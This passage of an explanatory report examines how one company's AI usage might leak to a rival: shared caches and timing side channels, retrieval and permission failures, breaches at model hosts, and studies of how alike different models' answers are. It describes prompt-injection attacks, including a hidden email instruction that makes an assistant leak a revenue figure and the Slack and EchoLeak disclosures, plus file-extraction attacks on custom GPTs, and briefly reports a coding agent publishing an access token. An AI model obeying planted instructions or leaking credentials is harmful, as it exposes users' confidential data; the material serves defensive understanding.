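OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks did not share a cache between separate accounts when Fahey called them directly, but all three did when called through OpenRouter. Groq's usage figures showed a 100% hit rate between different OpenRouter users, while OpenAI's showed 4.8%. Fireworks did not report hits in that test, but the sharing was detectable from its reply times. The sharing stopped when users connected their own provider accounts to OpenRouter.

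Usage figures are a more serious leak than reply times because they show how many tokens came from the cache, without the noise that affects timing. Fahey suggests that an attacker could use the sharing to reconstruct whole prompts, but Gu and colleagues had tried this and failed. Fahey's experiment covered one model per provider and used random text from Fahey's own accounts. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and may have changed its system since.

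The same problem can arise in any software that sends all its customers' requests through one account. If Alder and Birch buy such maintenance software from the same vendor, the provider sees only the vendor's account, so the two firms could share a cache even if both have excellent contracts. For two rivals, this is a more realistic danger than a flaw at the provider.

Vendors can prevent shared caches from revealing one customer's questions to another. OpenAI lets them give each customer a separate cache key, partly to stop what it calls "cache-hit probing". However, Fahey found that on older models the key only influenced which machine handled a request. Google Cloud advises vendors to match cache boundaries to each user's permissions. Alder cannot see whether its vendor has done either, so it would have to ask the vendor.

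### Caches that reuse the answer

A semantic cache saves answers and returns them when someone asks a similar question. In an example from Song and colleagues, one user asks for "suggestions for a comedy movie" and another asks the system to "recommend a comedy movie". Because the requests mean nearly the same thing, the cache returns a saved answer without calling the model. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, can return replies two to ten times faster.

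This creates a timing signal that does not depend on exact wording, so an attacker only needs to guess the subject. Song and colleagues distinguished cache hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy after one attempt and 95.4% after five, again in their own test system.

A semantic cache can leak much more than a prompt cache because it returns text. Suppose the vendor's software uses Alder's test report to answer Alder's question about refrigerator breakdowns, and saves the answer. If Birch asks a similar question and the cache does not separate customers, Birch could receive the answer written for Alder, including the finding about door seals. Birch would not need to measure response times or even know that a cache existed.

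Some applications and gateways use a stricter cache that returns a saved answer only if the whole prompt is identical. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) calls this an exact-response cache. A long prompt is unlikely to match another customer's by accident, but a short, common question could well match, even when its answer depends on a customer's own files.

### What protection costs

The simplest defence is to give every customer a separate cache. One way is to add a secret value, or salt, for each customer to the label under which the system files saved results. Alder's and Birch's copies of the data sheet then have different labels, so neither firm's request can match the other's saved results.

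The delay from separate caches depends on how often different customers send the same openings. Gu and colleagues expected this to be rare for long texts. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% across three datasets. In their tests, separate caches lengthened the wait for the first word by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang (2026) measured an increase of about 45% in *Mirage*, on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load.

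These costs have led researchers to look for ways to keep some sharing:

| Defence | How it works | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Keeps each saved passage private until a detector finds no sensitive content in it | Up to 40.58% less added delay than separate caches; over 94% of attacks stopped |
| Pennas and colleagues | Notes when a second user reuses a passage, then stops other users from reusing what follows it | Up to 70% more reuse and 30% less delay than separate caches; about 96% of prompts with secrets protected |
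| Yan and Zhang | Counts different continuations of the same opening and, when there are too many, delays replies so that hits look like misses | Attacks succeed about as often as random guessing; up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches |

None of the three defences suits Alder well. Chu and colleagues' detector looks mainly for personal details, so it would probably treat a finding about door seals as safe to share unless the operator had listed Alder's project names as sensitive. The other two react to repeated guessing, but Birch already has the data sheet and needs only one guess. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop a correct first guess, and say that only full isolation gives complete protection.

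## Can retrieval, memory or software faults expose another customer's data?

A vendor can mix up its customers in the document store its software searches, just as it can in a cache. Birch would then receive passages from Alder's report without having to guess any of the text. A contract that forbids training would not prevent this, because the leak does not involve the model's weights.

### How a document gets into an answer

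Suppose Alder and Birch both use a maintenance assistant from the same vendor, and each has uploaded its files. The assistant works in four steps:

1. It splits every document into passages, often of a few hundred words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors in an index.
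3. When someone asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages with the most similar vectors.
4. The software adds the best few passages to the model's context, and the model answers from them.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

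Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Birch's engineer asks, "Why do our refrigerators break down?" The question's vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the software fetches the two passages whose vectors are closest to it.

| Passage in the index | Owner | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
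| Worn door seals cause most breakdowns | Alder | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| Dirty condenser coils make the compressor overheat | Birch | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| A pressure sensor detects seal wear weeks ahead | Alder | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| The warranty covers parts for two years | Birch | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |

If the search covers all four passages, the model receives Alder's finding along with Birch's note on condenser coils and tells Birch to check the door seals. The search has worked as designed, since Alder's passage is the best match. The vectors don't record who owns a passage, so the software has to store the owner separately and check it.

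The check should come before the search. If the software searches only Birch's passages, the model gets the note on coils and the warranty. If it searches everything and then removes Alder's passages, the model gets only the note on coils. Birch sees no text from Alder, but the software has already fetched Alder's passage, so an error in the removal step or careless logging could still expose it. Birch might also notice that it got one result instead of two and infer that another customer's files contain a better match.

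Separation can fail in three other places:

- **The index.** Keeping all customers in one index is convenient, but every feature that searches it then needs the filter, and a developer has to forget it only once. With a separate index for each customer, the software would have to open the wrong one.
- **The permissions.** Inside a company, the original files usually carry an access control list, which names the people who may read them. CrowdStrike's *Data Leakage* explains that this list often gets lost or ignored when software splits documents and turns them into vectors. An employee can then get answers from a file that she could not open. Even a faithful copy of the list goes out of date when someone loses access to the original.
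- **The weights.** A company may fine-tune a model on documents that only some of its staff may read. There are then no passages to filter, because the documents' content is spread through the weights. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, give the example of a model that learns pay policies from personnel files and reveals them, perhaps in other words, to an employee outside that department.

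### How much retrieval systems give away

A model can be made to repeat text that retrieval puts in its context. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked 25 customized versions of ChatGPT whose builders had added their own files. All 25 revealed text from those files within two queries. With 100 queries, the researchers copied 41% of a 77,000-word book word for word, and 3% of a collection of about 1.6 million words.

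A retrieved passage, unlike training text, is already in the model's context, and telling the model to keep it secret is poor protection. The 41% figure doesn't measure how often a commercial product searches the wrong customer's files, because the assistants under attack were supposed to search the files they exposed, even if their builders had not meant to give those files away. No published study appears to have measured how often retrieval gives one customer another's data.

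There is also no good figure for how often employees learn something they should not from ordinary use of a fine-tuned company model.

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, cite a November 2024 report that customers of the company's Copilot assistant found it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Copilot searches with the permissions of the person who asks, so the most likely cause is that the firms had given too many people access to those files. Before Copilot, an employee would have needed to know where to look for them.

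### Memory, connectors and hidden instructions

An assistant's memory is often a retrieval store too, and it needs the same separation. Its notes are harder to label, because a general lesson that an agent draws from Alder's session has no original file whose access list the software could copy.

Connectors link an assistant to other systems, such as a mailbox, a file store or a customer database. The safest design gives the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. If it signs in for everybody through one account with broad access, anyone who can chat with it may be able to read whatever that account can. CrowdStrike also warns that agents pass data between tools, so information from a protected system can end up in a less protected one.

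With a connector, Alder's data can reach Birch even if the two firms share no supplier. Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate this with an email assistant. An outsider emails an employee to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message, for example in white text on a white background. The hidden text instructs the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose the date with that number. When the employee asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the figure, $7 million, and suggests 7 May. The employee sees a harmless date and sends the reply.

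Filters on incoming or outgoing mail would not reliably catch this, because the hidden request looks much like one the employee's manager might make and the reply contains no confidential words.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in commercial products. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an instruction in a public Slack channel could make Slack's assistant put a secret from a private channel into a link that would send the secret to the attacker if the user clicked it. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract company data by sending a single email, without the user clicking anything. Slack and Microsoft fixed the flaws, and neither reported evidence that an attacker had used them against a customer.

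### Participant-aware access control

Because filters and detectors always miss some attacks, Bhatt and colleagues propose a fixed rule that content may enter training, retrieval or generation only if everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to see it. When the assistant drafts a reply to an outsider, it needs the employee's explicit consent to retrieve any passage the outsider could not read. Under this rule, the revenue figure would never reach the model without the employee's knowledge, however well the attacker hid the request.

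Under the rule for fine-tuning, a person may use a model only if they may read every document it was fine-tuned on. Suppose everyone at Alder may read the staff handbook, but only the engineers may read the test reports. A model for the whole company could then be fine-tuned only on the handbook. A model fine-tuned on both would be more useful, but only the engineers could use it.

Bhatt and colleagues represent this as a graph in which a line connects each document to each person or group allowed to read it. The company needs a biclique, a set of documents and a set of readers in which every reader has a line to every document. Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the graph grows. They therefore use a shortcut. For each access list in the company, they collect all the documents that everyone on it may read and add anyone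 else who may read all of them. They then keep the combination with the most lines. Microsoft sells Copilot Tuning, a product based on this approach that fine-tunes models on a company's own documents.

The guarantee depends on correct access lists. If a firm has left its chief executive's emails open to all staff, the rule lets the assistant retrieve them for any employee. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that permissions change. An employee who loses access to one of a model's training documents should also lose access to the model. The rule also makes assistants less helpful in correspondence with outsiders, because little company material is open to both sides.

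A vendor that serves both Alder and Birch could not train a shared model on either firm's files, because the two firms have no confidential documents in common.

### Faults that showed users each other's data

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes the best-documented fault of this kind. In March 2023 ChatGPT kept user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, which its servers reached through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, a bug in an open-source library left the answer in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually this caused an error, but when the data was of the expected type, a user saw someone else's information. A change that OpenAI made at 1 a.m. on March 20 caused a spike in cancellations.

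Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and may have seen the first message of a new one. The bug may also have revealed names, addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed very few people's details had reached someone else. Birch could not have chosen whose data it saw, but it would have learned something about Alder from a chat title such as "Door seal test results".

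Users exposed a larger number of chats themselves, often without realizing it. When someone shares a chat by link, the service creates a web page that search engines may list. In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. Their owners had ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, and OpenAI soon removed the option. A few weeks later Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok.

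Shared Claude chats appeared in search engines in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports 200 or more, while Staunstrup (2026), in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, reports thousands, some containing cryptographic keys or medical records. Anthropic has since fixed the problem. Of all the incidents, this would have been the easiest for a competitor to exploit, because anyone could search for a firm's name.

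In October 2026, Cybernews researchers found an unprotected store of files belonging to 302.ai, a reseller that offers many AI models through one service. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports a total of 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) reports that the files also included business documents. Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) attributes the leak to a database that 302.ai had left unprotected on the internet. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor found the files before the researchers did. Customers of a reseller have to trust its storage as well as the model provider's.

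### Break-ins at the companies that host models

Many firms use open models through hosting companies, and several of these companies had incidents in the second half of 2026. Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, had two in October. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the first incident reached some customers' datasets and unfinished models. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the second exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a popular office application whose users may never have heard of Fireworks.

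NEAR AI (2026) reported a break-in through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in NEAR AI's confidential mode. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, gives the causes of three other incidents, at Together AI, Phala and Novita.

| Company and date | Cause | Data at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI, June and July | A coding agent published an access token in a public code repository | Stored samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days |
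| Fireworks AI, early October | Someone used internal credentials | Account and billing details; for a few customers, secrets, datasets and unfinished models |
| Fireworks AI, October 24 | A break-in at the cloud company that hosts its machines | Tens of thousands of files, some with customer data |
| Phala, October 21 to November 8 | An attacker took over a server that lacked the full protections | Requests to one DeepSeek model, as the server processed them |
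| NEAR AI, November 8 | A flaw in SGLang | Account details of about 100 users, chat histories of 18 agents, requests in progress |
| Novita, dates not given | A routing error | Some requests that went to the developer MiniMax without customers expecting it |

Dragos, an industrial security company, tried to catch such thefts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, presented the results on November 19. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to popular AI services, each containing unique web links and working login details for empty cloud accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried to log in, the team knew somebody had read that prompt.

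*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos found intruders at three hosting companies, none of which had noticed them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and they tested some of the stolen keys within hours. At the other two companies, the stolen prompts included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. That setting limits what a host stores, but an intruder on the server can copy a prompt as it arrives.

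Customers' prompts can also be read without a break-in. Cornelißen describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, where some sellers offered low prices, turned on logging and read the requests they received. A Chinese AI lab's system opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. This happened even when Dragos sent prompts through American companies that resell the lab's models. In one case, a link appeared in a company chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Automated software might explain many of the visits, but this case looks like people passing around a customer's prompt. It doesn't show that the lab trained on the prompts.

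OpenRouter announced on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter had still not named the three providers by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself, and the company plans to use Dragos's method for regular checks.

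### Old failures, new failures and training

Most of these incidents could have happened to any online service. Programmers published access tokens and left databases open long before chatbots existed, and the ChatGPT bug was in a general-purpose library. The coding agent at Together AI made a mistake that people often make too. Hidden instructions are specific to AI because they work only on software that treats the text it reads as possible commands. Fine-tuned models that reveal restricted documents are also specific to AI. Older company search engines could also ignore permissions, but an assistant can combine and restate what it finds, so the reader may not see which file it came from.

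AI services may also be less well protected than older ones. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, only 2% of which required a login at the web level. An exposed endpoint does not necessarily contain anyone's data, so the figure is not a count of leaks.

Since March 2023, at least eleven faults, exposures and break-ins have put customers' AI conversations or files within reach of outsiders, eight of them in June 2026 or later. There has been no publicly confirmed case of leakage between customers through training in that time. The difference is probably real, since anyone who obtains a log can simply read it, but the comparison overstates it because leakage through training is much harder to notice. If a provider had trained on Dragos's prompts without anyone opening the links,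 Dragos would have seen no sign of it.

Anyone who steals training data can read it without using a model. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, found 221,303 working passwords and keys in datasets that anyone could download from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These passwords and keys did not come from customers' prompts, but Fireworks' customers lost private datasets in much the same readable form.

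Few of the outsiders in these cases were competitors. The thieves at the three hosting companies wanted credentials, and would probably have been much less interested in Alder's test report than in a cloud password in the same log. Birch is more likely to see Alder's findings through a shared index with a missing filter, because the findings would appear in the answer to Birch's own question. To test for this, Alder could, with the vendor's permission, upload a document about an invented fault and then ask about that fault from a second customer account.

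## How similar are the answers that different customers receive?

Even if nothing leaks, Birch may receive Alder's idea because the model tends to propose it to anyone who asks. How often this happens depends on how much the model's answers vary. Researchers can test this by asking it the same question many times.

Similar answers are a problem only for some questions. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, notes that users want answers to agree on facts and to vary when they brainstorm. Alder and Birch should get the same answer about the legal limit on a refrigerant, but a product plan loses much of its value if a rival gets it too.

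### Measuring sameness

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. To see the range of its answers, researchers send it the same prompt repeatedly, often 50 times. Even so, an idea that appears in 1% of the model's answers will be missing from about 60% of sets of 50.

Researchers can compare one-word answers by counting exact matches. For longer texts, most measure the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. This method works on any number of texts, but the score doesn't show whether two answers contain the same idea. For that, a person or another model has to read each answer and label its main idea.

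With labels, researchers can calculate the chance that two customers get the same idea. If a model gives idea 1 with probability p₁, idea 2 with probability p₂ and so on, and the two answers are independent, then

chance of a match = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index uses the same sum of squares, with firms' market shares in place of ideas.

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each ask for one product idea. If the model has 100 equally likely ideas, the chance of a match is 100 × 0.01², or 1%. If instead one idea makes up 30% of the answers and 70 others make up 1% each, the chance is 0.3² + 70 × 0.01², or 9.7%. The popular idea accounts for 9 of the 9.7 percentage points. With more firms, a match between at least two of them soon becomes likely.

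| How the model spreads its ideas | Chance that two firms match | Chance that at least two of ten firms match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ideas at 1% each | 1% | 37% |
| One idea at 30%, 70 ideas at 1% each | 9.7% | 91% |

Some studies instead report the effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would be as varied as the real mixture. The usual formula is e raised to the power −Σ p ln p. The lopsided model in the table has an effective number of 36, but it produces a match 9.7% of the time, while 36 equally common ideas would do so only 2.8% of the time. A model with many rare ideas can therefore look varied by this measure and still often give rivals the same plan.

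If Birch uses a different model, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance of a match becomes p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ. Suppose Birch's model proposes the same 71 ideas, also with one at 30% and 70 at 1%, but its most likely idea is one that Alder's model proposes only 1% of the time. The chance of a match then falls from 9.7% to 1.3%. If both models have the same most likely idea, the chance stays at 9.7%, so switching provider helps only if the new model tends to propose different ideas.

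### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out whether different models tend toward the same ideas. It won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Allen School, University of Washington, 2026).

The researchers began with 37,426 questions that real people had put to GPT-4. They used GPT-4o to pick out the questions with many acceptable answers, and they reworded the unclear ones. This left 26,070 open-ended questions, which they named Infinity-Chat. About 58% of the questions asked for creative writing and 15.2% for brainstorming, though a question could fall into several categories. For the main test, they chose 100 questions and had people confirm that each was open-ended.

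Researchers tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each of the 25 answered 100 questions 50 times, producing 125,000 answers. They used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

A single model usually gave similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The average similarity between its 50 answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the pairings of model and question. Answers to unrelated questions had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

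Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The average similarity between the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

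In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to a question and took the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models, though they should all have come from one if each model had its own distinctive answers. The researchers warned that a user who combines several models may therefore not get real variety.

### The reanalysis

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford challenged this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, and collected new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

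Their main objection is to the null baseline, the similarity one would expect if nothing unusual were happening. The original study compared pairs of answers to the same question with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which might match an introduction to an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two people writing on the same subject would score higher than that.

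A fairer baseline is the similarity of two answers to the same question that contain different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find such pairs, Schaeffer and colleagues grouped answers to 50 questions by their vectors and compared answers from different groups. They also had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of answers to 15 questions. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of sameness.

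Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured came from answering the same question at a similar length and in the same chatty style, but not all of it did. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of same-question pairs had a similarity score above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The original study also did not compare the models' answers with human ones. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so a model that does the same may be following human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most came from AI, so they did not use those answers as a baseline.

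The finding about eight models has a similar gap, because nobody has measured what 25 independent writers would produce. If all 25 models drew their answers from the same pool, 50 random answers would come from about 22 of them. The observed eight lies between that and one, the number expected if every model were distinctive.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the time metaphors directly. They collected 50 from each of their 15 models, 750 in total, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to.

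| Comparison | Share of the 750 answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers contained several metaphors. These labels show one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, whereas the original study described two main clusters, river and weaver. River appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

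This corrects the description, but it does not make the answers more varied. Of the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Two customers who each received one of these answers at random would both get the river 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Across all 12, the most common idea appeared in about 48% of the answers that Claude could classify, which implies that two answers would match at least 23% of the time. Claude could not classify about a fifth of the answers, and those may have been more varied.

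Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply, but the current version of their paper is more cautious than the one their critics quote. It calls the unrelated-question figure "not a matched baseline", and it describes two "visually prominent regions" in the chart of time metaphors, where the earlier version described two primary clusters.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) supplied some of the missing human evidence by comparing answers from models and people to the same prompts in several languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Each person answered only once, so the fairer comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is about 0.09. The human sample was small, with only about three writers to compare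 with each resampled model. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than the models' were.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Researchers can avoid the dispute over embeddings by asking for answers short enough to check for exact matches. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) did this with 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models. The October version covers 105 models from more than twenty developers, and each model answered each prompt up to eight times.

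Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers varied much more in some other categories. For virtues, the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

The broadest prompt asked only for a word. The models gave 122 different words, but "serendipity" made up 372 of the 816 answers, or 46%. Two customers who each received one of these answers at random would get the same word about 21% of the time. If the 122 words were equally likely, the two customers would get the same word less than 1% of the time.

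Parikh compared the models with people by using published lists of examples that American undergraduates named for various categories around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that both sources covered. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For example, only 31% of students named oak first when listing trees.

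Countries were the largest exception. About two thirds of the students named their own, the United States, while the models named it in only 2 of 820 answers. The tasks also differed, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first. A more diverse group of people would probably have given even more varied answers.

Because a model that gives the same answer eight times can inflate these figures, Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in 14 categories. The top answer got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. If Alder and Birch each picked a model at random, the top answer would be both models' most frequent answer more than half the time.

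When a model doesn't give the most common answer, it usually gives the same second choice as the other models. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution."

Without the instruction to answer in a single word, 95% of the replies still named oak first, so the instruction did not create the pattern. But the one-word limit did change the result in categories whose answers are names. When asked for a painter, the models usually answered Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

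*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a test closer to business use than asking models to name a tree. Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. Among answers that recommended a place to put $10,000, 98% recommended an index fund. An index fund may simply be sensible advice, so this agreement is weak evidence that models lack ideas.

### Poems with shared and separate habits

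Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for repeated wording on a much larger scale. They had 16 open models write 1.13 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. They had a group of models write 70,680 different prompts so that the wording of any one prompt would not shape the results.

Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other word choices were typical of one model family. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on the model's size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Some openings were nearly identical across companies. When asked for a haiku about prison, an OLMo model began "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model began "Cold steel walls confine".

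The amount of repetition also depended on the form. Matthews and Hamilton measured it with the Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct content words that two poems have in common:

J = (words in both poems) / (words in either poem)

Among poems of the same form on the same subject, haiku were the most repetitive, scoring 0.159, and couplets were the least, scoring 0.082. A haiku has only seventeen syllables, which leaves little room for unusual choices.

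The models could write more varied poems than they usually did. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed nearly 3,800 different words. But the most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 poems by people. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the human collection contains published work and is far smaller, and the top 1% of a larger collection includes more pairs.

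Matthews and Hamilton counted words, so they could not tell whether two poems made the same point. Their results do show that a customer who switched from Gemma to another model would stop seeing "plea" in a third of the poems but would keep seeing "light".

### Are models growing more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues at Duke University (2026) tested whether models have converged over time. They gave two tasks to 69 models that 12 providers had released between March 2023 and July 2026. One was a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects, such as a shoe, and the other was the 100 open-ended questions from the Artificial Hivemind study. They got usable answers from 68 models on one task and 67 on the other.

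The researchers grouped the models into nine successive release periods and, within each period, measured the distance between answers from different providers (1 minus the cosine similarity, so a lower figure means more similar answers). For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. For the open-ended questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no single model caused the trend, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the distance fell every time.

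The fall on the creativity test is large, but Patel and colleagues took only one answer from each model for each prompt. They also turned each list of uses into a single vector, so two lists could score as similar because of their general content even if few individual uses matched.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested how well embedding similarity matches human judgment. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with their ratings of meaning, while a method that compared the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606. Embedding similarity barely reflected form, such as length, headings and lists. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for shared meaning and 1 out of 5 for shared form.

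Qiu and colleagues then compared 15 open models on 25 measures, using one model per year from each of five developers from 2024 to 2026. Models from different developers grew 10% closer by embedding distance, which agrees with the Duke result, but moved 9.6% further apart by sentence-level matching. Over the same period, each model's answers became more repetitive on most measures. So two firms that rely on the same model may now be more likely to get similar answers, while firms that use different models may be getting answers that differ more in the details. Most of the models tested were small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

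In Parikh's results, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than older ones, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no overall trend among models of comparable size.

The results differ again when the measure is the range of facts instead of the similarity between models. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) announces a study that compared chatbots with web search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports that the 27 systems in the study drew on a wider range of claims than chatbots did three years ago, but that even the most varied was nearly 19% behind a simple web search.

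### What changes when a firm switches provider

Three of the studies measured how similar one model's answers are both to each other and to other models' answers. Each study used different questions, so the figures are comparable only within each row.

| Study | Same model asked again | Different models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Above 0.8 in 79% of cases | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated questions |
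| *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.657 for different people |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.11 for random pairs of answers |

Switching to another model gives more variety than asking the same one again, but usually not as much as asking another person. Qiu and colleagues put the effect on a common scale:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within one model)

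N is 1 when another model's answer is as close to the first as a repeat from the same model would be, and 0 when it is no closer than a randomly chosen answer. N was 0.905 for embedding similarity and 0.805 for sentence-level matching, but 0.341 for a measure of shared phrases and about 0.1 for the way answers open and close. A firm that switches models therefore gets noticeably different wording and presentation, but much of the same content.

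The choice of new model also matters. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given what the other models said:

surprise = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that agree)

An answer that half of the others gave scores 1 bit, and one that a thirty-second of them gave scores 5. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, averaging 1.00, and Microsoft's small open model Phi-4 was the least conventional, averaging 5.30. Models from the leading American companies averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese companies 1.59, so switching between the big providers, even across countries, would change little on average.

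Parikh checked 22 Phi-4 answers that no other model had given, and only 15 were valid. Most of the other seven, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather, did not fit the category. When Parikh asked for minimal randomness, Phi-4's score fell to 3.32, so chance, rather than different preferences, produced much of its variety.

Alder would therefore gain little by moving from one large provider to another for a short question with an obvious favourite answer. A product plan leaves more room for differences, so the benefit of switching depends on whether both models would propose the self-ordering door seal first. None of these studies asked models to write plans from a company's own documents, and Alder and Birch would send different documents, so nobody knows how often their plans would match.

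## Why are the answers alike, and what makes them differ?

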